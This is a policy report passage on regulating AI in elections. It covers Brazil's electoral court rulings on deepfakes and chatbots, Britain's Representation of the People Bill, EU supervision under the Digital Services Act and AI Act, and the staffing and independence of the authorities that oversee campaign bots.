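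The exemption for conventions is more questionable. By four votes to three, the court held that streaming a convention online does not automatically turn an endorsement into early campaigning, and that judges must look at the content, language, audience and context. A party can now show a realistic synthetic endorsement to its delegates, stream it to the country and argue that the audience was internal. Parties hold conventions only between 20 July and 5 August, but supporters can keep sharing the clip for much longer. If Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign had used the avatar in its television airtime, the ban would very probably have applied.

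### Other rulings and the number of cases

More than 50 pending cases depended on the avatar decision, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). Some concerned videos that simulated political endorsements and reports of opinion polls that did not exist.

An earlier decision shows how strict the court could be. In May the TSE (2026) unanimously rejected an appeal by Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024, over the manipulation of a person's image and voice on a social network. The judges treated the deepfake ban as objective, meaning that using a deepfake breaches it whatever the campaign intended, and imposed a fine. This approach avoids the need to prove intent, which defeated the American prosecutors in the robocall case. The ruling came about a year and a half after the election.

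On 14 August the TSE (2026) confirmed part of an urgent order against Lindbergh Farias, a Workers' Party member of Congress. The Liberal Party had complained about an Instagram post attacking Flávio Bolsonaro. The court held that realistic AI images need a label even when they serve political criticism. Less than three weeks later it refused the Workers' Party's request over the avatar. The two cases can be distinguished legally, since the first concerned a missing label on a public post and the second a video at a party event. A Workers' Party supporter could still reasonably ask why the court treated an Instagram post as public but not a convention streamed online.

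Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* reports that a research centre and the legal database Jusbrasil found 403 electoral court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, with a 356 per cent rise in 2026. Whatever earlier period the rise is measured against, at most about 330 of the decisions date from 2026. One video can lead to several rulings, and some rulings find no breach, so the number of decisions can differ from the number of deepfakes. Still, a few hundred decisions in a country with more than 155 million voters suggests that judges saw only a small part of what circulated. South Korea's election commission, which uses removal requests instead of judgments, counted thousands of violations in one presidential election.

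Unlabelled material was probably far more common than these cases. aRede's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026), published in September, reported a survey that found candidates using AI without the required notice. Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro were the main targets of false content. A Brazilian candidate who leaves the label off AI-made campaign material has usually committed a breach. The survey is therefore better evidence of rule-breaking than research in the United States, where researchers could not tell whether unlabelled campaign images broke any law.

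Judges across the country had to apply all this within weeks. Five days before the vote, *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA* (Archegas, 2026), an article in the legal publication JOTA, reported that a project following the rulings had found both unprecedented interpretations and difficulties in applying the rules. Both are unsurprising, since local judges were applying new wording and the top court defined its central term a month before the vote. Under the resolution, judges must consult the court's database of decisions before they act against false claims about the voting system. A similar duty for deepfake cases would make rulings more consistent.

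### Censorship, vague terms and judicial power

Boselli and colleagues support most of the resolution but have reservations about the longer blackout, the reversed burden of proof, platform liability and the removal of accounts. They ask the court to clarify these points so that judges apply the rules consistently.

The reversed burden of proof is the most dangerous of the four for ordinary people. Someone who reposts a genuine recording received on WhatsApp cannot explain how it was made, and could lose a case over it if the politician in it calls it a fake. As a safeguard, the court requires judges to justify the reversal and allows it only where proving manipulation would be excessively hard for the complainant. It would be fairer to reverse the burden only for campaigns, their vendors and whoever first published the material.

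A common fear about platform liability is that companies will delete anything doubtful. The resolution requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post and to allow an appeal, and users can go to court to restore it. But as Boselli and colleagues point out, these rights apply only to certain kinds of paid content, such as falsehoods about the voting system or political violence against women. These clauses give no equivalent guarantee to someone whose satirical clip a platform removes because it lacks a label. Extending the right of appeal to all removals under the AI rules would put little extra burden on the court.

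Accounts have better protection from court-ordered removal. A court can remove a fake or automated profile only after a hearing with a full defence, and only for repeated electoral crimes or for claims about the election that courts have already found false. Platforms may delete these accounts on their own initiative. These rules would be hard to defend in the United States, where the Supreme Court protects anonymous leaflets, but Brazil's constitution guarantees free expression while expressly forbidding anonymity.

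The broadest objection is that the same judges write the rules, interpret them, supervise the companies and punish offenders. Brazilians have reason to take the scale of judicial power seriously, because in 2024 Moraes, acting for the Supreme Court, blocked X nationwide for more than five weeks after it defied court orders and failed to appoint a legal representative.

Nunes Marques answered part of this objection when he presented the resolution. He said that it was not a package of measures to threaten and punish people in the election, and that the court wanted debate to flourish, especially in the street, where algorithms have no influence. Coutinho (2026) reported in June, in *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético*, that another judge, Floriano de Azevedo Marques, defended preventive measures, arguing that generative AI had made the electoral courts'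 work harder. In August the TSE (2026) created a council of experts from ten fields to advise its president on disinformation and AI.

Advice does not limit the electoral court's power. The stronger checks are the ban on inventing penalties, the public hearing, and review by the Supreme Court, which in 2022 refused to suspend an earlier resolution on election falsehoods. That review is not fully independent, because three of the electoral court's seven judges also sit on the Supreme Court. The electoral court can act quickly because it does not have to wait for Congress, but this also makes its power dangerous. It was able to ban chatbot recommendations seven months before the vote, and also to redefine a deepfake during the campaign.

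### What the companies must report after the vote

Companies that filed compliance plans must send the court a final report by 19 December 2026. The report must compare results with each target in the plan and list any technical failures during the election. It must also state how much material the company removed on its own initiative and how many coordinated fake networks and accounts it acted against. The companies must publish everything that is not restricted, in a form that allows comparison between elections.

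The results of the chatbot stress tests do not have to appear in these reports, because the ordinance keeps them in the restricted part. The public should still get an overall indicator for each safeguard, but the company chooses how to measure it. Voters who want to know how often a chatbot recommended a candidate in October must rely on outside tests, such as those by ITS Rio and the Fundação Getulio Vargas. The court can compare those tests with the restricted results and order an audit if the two differ.

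## The powers, staff and cooperation authorities need

Few electoral authorities have powers as broad as those of Brazil's electoral court. Most have only some of the powers they need to oversee AI campaigning, and data protection regulators, platform regulators and courts have the rest.

### Who holds which power

| Power | What an authority needs it for | Who holds it in Britain | Who holds it in the EU |
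|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information before opening a case | Learning who runs a system and how many voters it reaches | The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), for suspected misuse of personal data | The European Commission, from the largest platforms and search engines |
| Inspect a system from the inside | Reading its instructions and logs | The ICO, for how it handles personal data | The European Commission, for general-purpose AI models |
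| Issue urgent orders | Pausing a bot before polling day | Courts | The European Commission against the largest platforms, and mostly courts against campaigns |
| Share evidence | Passing a case to the body that can act on it | The Electoral Commission, once a pending bill gives it a clear legal basis | Depends on national law |

Officials don't need most of these powers to test a bot by posing as voters. But if a test shows that a texting bot gives the wrong polling day, they need its instructions and logs to find out how many voters it misled and why. The US Federal Election Commission can demand such records, but a subpoena requires four votes, and throughout the midterm campaign the commission had too few members to cast them.

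### Britain's Representation of the People Bill

Ministers plan to raise the Electoral Commission's maximum fine from £20,000 to £500,000 per offence. According to the UK government's *Representation of the People Bill 2026* (2026), they will do this through secondary legislation, not in the bill itself, with safeguards for smaller parties. They accept that larger parties can regard the current maximum as a "cost of doing business". By the earlier estimates, the higher fine would deter a parliamentary candidate but probably not a national campaign with as much to gain as Vote Leave.

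The Commission would also take on offences by candidates and third-party campaigners in a single constituency. At present only the police and the courts can pursue these, and prosecutors usually decide that a criminal case would be disproportionate. The change matters for AI because the Commission currently has no enforcement powers over a bot that works for one parliamentary candidate. It would also add a lot of work. If 1 per cent of the 4,515 candidates who stood in 2024 led to a case, the Commission would have 45, more than three times the number of investigations it concluded in 2024/25.

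The bill gives the Commission an explicit right to share information with other regulators and the police. If its staff found that a campaign bot was collecting voters' political opinions unlawfully, they could send the evidence to the ICO without first arguing about whether the law allowed them to share it.

The Commission would still have to open a formal investigation before it could compel a platform, vendor or provider to give it evidence. The ICO can ask anyone for information about a suspected offence without opening an investigation. In its *Second reading briefing*, Full Fact asks Parliament to give the Commission the same power. A House of Lords committee recommended this in 2020, and the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, did so in 2021.

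Full Fact's proposal would let the Commission demand documents whenever it needed them to carry out its functions. For a campaign bot, these could include thousands of voters' private conversations. A narrower power would meet most of the Commission's needs. Before opening a case, officials could ask a vendor who its customer is, how many conversations the bot has held and what instructions it follows. They would need to open a formal investigation to see anything a voter wrote.

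The Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, gave evidence on the bill to a committee of MPs in late November 2026. Kambo (2026) reports in *Loose ends*, for Spotlight on Corruption, that he welcomed the bill but wanted several of its political finance provisions strengthened. He also called the time for consulting and training parties, candidates and volunteers "tight". The government has tabled almost 300 amendments, one of them five pages long. Sam Hartley, the Commission's director of policy, told MPs that campaigners need reassurance that Parliament will eventually consolidate electoral law. A volunteer treasurer who cannot follow the donation rules is unlikely to apply them correctly to a free AI model.

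By early December the bill was in committee in the House of Lords, where peers examine it line by line. The Commons had considered it on 2 September, along with a new clause that would treat every cryptocurrency donation to a party as coming from an impermissible donor (Hansard, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026). AI is a small part of a very large bill. The first amendments listed in the Lords concern its plan to lower the voting age to 16 (UK Parliament, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026).

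Ministers have rejected a ban on deepfakes of politicians sought by several peers. A separate proposal in the UK Parliament, *Lord Doyle's amendment, After Clause 73*, would extend the ban on political advertising on television and radio to online video and audio, including YouTube and smart speakers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce it. The House had not yet considered the amendment. It would stop a campaign from buying an AI-made video advertisement on a streaming service, but would not cover a texting bot or a chatbot's written answer about the candidates.

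### How the EU divides the work

EU member states run their own elections and enforce their own spending rules. The European Commission supervises the largest online services under the Digital Services Act, and a national regulator in each country, called the digital services coordinator, supervises the smaller ones. The European Board for Digital Services and the European Commission have published a toolkit of methods that these coordinators have tried during elections.

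Services that reach 45 million monthly users in the EU join the top tier under the Digital Services Act and take on extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections. The European Commission added ChatGPT to this tier on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the duties (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

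The European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. But the designation may cover only part of what voters use, because ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, though the question is open. This matters in elections because some chatbots gave out-of-date answers in California's primary when they did not search.

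The European Commission also publishes guidelines on elections for these large services. The current version, European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), dates from April 2024. The Commission opened a two-week consultation on a revised draft on 10 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines*, platforms should:

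- label deepfakes clearly, keep the label on when users share them, and quickly take down illegal deepfakes of candidates;
- detect networks of fake accounts early and dismantle them;
- test their recommendation systems for manipulation before every national election, and record every change to them in the six months before the vote;
- give candidates a dedicated channel for reporting threats and impersonation, on equal terms for all;
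- report to the European Commission and national authorities within 30 days of an election, and publish a version of the report.

The record of changes would have helped the investigators of TikTok in the Romanian case. But the guidelines only recommend measures, and only to the largest services. Convos and its competitors would be far too small to be covered. The main changes the European Commission lists also focus more on deepfakes and platforms' feeds than on what a chatbot tells a voter who asks about the candidates.

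The AI Act fills part of that gap on paper, because its high-risk class covers a party's persuasion system. The class, listed in Annex III, excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans canvassing routes. Systems in the class would need risk management, human oversight and automatic logs.

None of these duties applies yet, and until they do, no EU rule obliges a campaign to log what its bot tells voters. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. They are now due to start on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). By then France will have elected a president, and Poland will have elected a new parliament if it keeps to its normal timetable.

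Electoral authorities will probably not supervise this class. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires each country to give the job to its data protection authority or another body with equivalent guarantees of independence. This summer's amendments gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole charge of systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of AI inside the very large platforms and search engines. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists certain Annex III systems among the exceptions to this change, so data protection authorities are likely to keep supervising most election systems.

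Data protection authorities know how to handle sensitive records and are independent of ministers. They know less about campaign law, and an electoral authority will have to ask them for a bot's logs. The Dutch data protection authority has shown that such a body can test chatbots before an election.

### One chatbot, several supervisors or none

If a party in an EU country hires a vendor to run a chatbot on the party's website using another company's model, the body in charge depends on what goes wrong.

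| Fault | Body that could act | Limit on what it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The bot does not identify itself as AI | The national supervisor for the AI Act | Some countries have been slow to name one |
| It records voters' political opinions unlawfully | The data protection authority | It can act on the data but not on the bot's claims |
| It carries no notice of who paid for it | The national authority for political advertising | It is unsettled whether every reply is an advertisement |
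| Its cost is missing from the accounts | The electoral or party finance authority | It sees only what the party declares |
| Fake accounts on a large platform send voters to it | The European Commission | It acts against the platform, not the party |
| It gives the wrong polling day by mistake | Often nobody | Most offences require intent |
| It keeps no log | Probably the data protection authority | Not before December 2027 |

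Up to five bodies could open cases on the same bot, though some countries combine two or three of their roles in one office. None of the five would see the whole case, and possibly none would have jurisdiction over the fault that harms voters most directly.

Some of these jobs were unassigned in 2026. Kovalchuk (2026) explains in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that AI systems have had to identify themselves to users since 2 August. Four days later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not named a national supervisor, so Danish voters had nowhere in the country to send complaints.

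A small public chatbot can escape every supervisor. The Dutch voting aid keus.nl belonged to no party, so it had no campaign accounts, and it was much too small for the European Commission to supervise. Its maker could have said it was meant to inform voters, not influence them, which would also have kept it out of the high-risk class.

Regulators know that their duties overlap. The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's data protection authorities cooperate, consulted on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Services Act. Four of the 33 respondents were public authorities, and they asked mainly for legal certainty, practical cooperation and a way to avoid conflicting enforcement (EDPB, 2026). The resulting *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) state that a platform that finds a systemic risk in its service will probably also have to assess the effect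 on personal data. An electoral authority should ask to see both the systemic risk assessment and the data protection assessment, since the company has to write them anyway.

A simple agreement between the regulators would prevent the worst delays. The regulator that receives a complaint about a campaign system would remain responsible for the complaint until another regulator accepted it in writing. Each would name a contact who answered the phone at weekends during the campaign, and all would save evidence in the same format. They should rehearse a case together a few months before the vote, so that they discover any gap in their legal right to share records then rather than in the final week.

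### Staff and budgets

Small teams do most of this work. On 2 August, the EU gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They serve 27 countries and must examine far more than elections.

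The Electoral Commission has 256 employees for all its duties. The US Federal Election Commission runs on roughly $80 million a year, much less than the AI investors' network of super PACs has raised.

Nigeria's electoral commission set up an AI division in its technology department in May 2025, ahead of the general election due in early 2027. Much of the division's purpose is to help the commission use AI in its own work, such as planning logistics and informing voters, but it is also meant to counter disinformation. A team like this would have some of the skills needed to test campaign bots, but it would also need a legal mandate and investigators.

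In Canada, the chief electoral officer, Stéphane Perrault, runs federal elections, and the Commissioner of Canada Elections investigates breaches of election law. This separation keeps the officials who count votes out of political disputes, but it also puts the people who know the correct voting facts in a different office from those who can punish false claims about voting. Perrault recommended in 2024 that chatbots be required to tell users where to find official information about voting.

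An authority that oversees only campaign systems can manage with far fewer people than the EU's unit, because it needs to check what bots tell voters but doesn't need to assess how dangerous the underlying models are. It would need at least about six permanent staff. Two engineers would run the tests and read instructions and logs, so the work could continue when one was away. A statistician would draw the samples and calculate what can be concluded from them. Two investigators would trace operators and interview campaign staff, and a lawyer would draft requests and pause orders.

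Electoral authorities would need extra staff during the campaign. Suppose 20 systems in a British general election each held more than 1,000 conversations. Testing each system with 149 conversations would take about 37 hours, and reading a random, redacted sample of 300 conversations from its log would take another 15. For all 20 systems, that comes to about 1,040 hours, or six people working full time for the 25 working days of the campaign. An American authority with 100 such systems to check over the same period would need 30 people.

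Warning candidates within three hours, as the Electoral Commission plans to do, also requires staff to work in shifts. Keeping one person on duty from 7 am to 11 pm every day takes 112 hours a week, or just over three full-time staff. Temporary staff from universities or other regulators could fill these shifts if they had no party ties and signed the same secrecy rules as everyone else.

If each permanent member of the team cost £80,000 a year, including pension and office costs, the total would be £480,000, slightly less than a single fine at the proposed new maximum. But the Treasury would keep the fines, so the Commission would have to ask Parliament for the money. An authority with a tighter budget could borrow engineers from a data protection regulator for the campaign, but it should employ at least one itself, because otherwise its staff could not judge what vendors told them.

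### Partisan and over-cautious authorities

An authority with more power to inspect and stop campaign systems can do more damage if a party controls it. Logs and instructions show which voters a campaign thinks it can win over and what it plans to tell them. Leaking them to a rival would give away more than most hacked emails could. Partisan officials could also test only the opposition's bots, or order a lawful pause that they would never have sought against their own side.

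Britain is arguing about a milder version of this problem. Since 2022, ministers have had the power to issue a strategy and policy statement that the Electoral Commission must take into account. Clause 78 of the bill would abolish that power, and Baroness Finn, a Conservative peer, has given notice that she will oppose the change. Unlock Democracy's *Electoral Commission Independence in the House of Lords* urges peers to keep the clause and notes that Lord Evans, who chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life, compared the power to "giving a toddler a gun". It is reasonable to want an unelected regulator to answer to somebody, and the Commission already answers to a committee of MPs. Ministers are the worst choice for that role because they compete in the elections the Commission oversees. For the same reason, the Commission should not rely for long on the Home Office unit that helped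 it build its deepfake detector.

Published criteria make favouritism harder, because officials would have to break their own rules in public to spare a favoured campaign. Before the campaign period, the authority could announce that it would test every system that holds more than a set number of conversations, in an order drawn by lot in front of the parties. It would also publish its definition of a breach and the error rate at which it would ask for a pause.

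Outside auditors could check the results. Suppose the governing party and the opposition each ran ten systems, and all six pause orders went to the opposition. By chance alone, that would happen about once in 185 times. This would not prove bias, because the opposition's systems might have been worse, but the auditors could compare the test transcripts to find out. The authority should not choose its own auditors. Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms select the firms that audit them, a weakness that Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in passing in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. It would be better for the national audit office or a court to appoint the auditors.

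Over-caution is harder to notice than bias. The press will blame officials who miss a fake video that spreads widely, but hardly anyone notices when a lawful joke is removed. An authority that wants to avoid criticism will tend to ask for too many removals, even when its staff are impartial. Removals can grow quickly under a broad rule, as in South Korea, where there are thousands a year.

Notifying those affected corrects some of this. The person who posted the material, or the campaign whose bot the authority wants to pause, should immediately receive the reasons and evidence, along with a way to object that works within a day. An urgent order should lapse after 48 hours unless a judge confirms it. After the election, the authority should publish how many requests and orders it made, how many a court or platform rejected, and which parties they affected. A rejection rate close to zero could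 mean officials chose their cases well or nobody dared to object, so the auditors should also read a sample of the orders.

### Work better left to others

Authorities should judge facts for which they are the official source, such as the polling date, the polling place and who may vote. They are badly placed to decide whether a chatbot is fair to each party. The Dutch and German tests produced different results depending on how the researchers measured fairness, and any state body that picked one measure would be taking a position on how parties should be compared. Universities can publish several competing measures without imposing any of them.

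Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that once OpenAI's duties under the Digital Services Act begin, vetted researchers will have a legal right to request its internal data. Unvetted researchers, such as nonprofit staff, can request publicly accessible data. Researchers have no such right to data from a vendor's texting bot. Legislators could extend the right to redacted samples from the largest campaign systems, so that the electoral authority is not the only body able to examine them.

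Journalists have a better record than regulators at finding hidden campaigning, as the British, Romanian and Dutch cases showed. They can protect a source inside a campaign or a vendor, and they need no statutory grounds to start asking questions. But they cannot compel anyone to answer, and a newspaper may favour one side. An authority can help them at little expense by publishing information it holds, including the vendors campaigns have declared and the number of automated conversations in each race.

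Courts should keep the power to punish individuals, annul results and decide whether one candidate lied about another. They are slow, but they hear both sides, which matters most when an order could silence a campaign.

Authorities can also make outside testing easier by publishing the correct answers they already have to questions about voting. If each authority published a few hundred answers for each area, in every language it serves and in a machine-readable format, anyone could check a chatbot or campaign bot against them. Vendors could do so before any voter got a wrong date.
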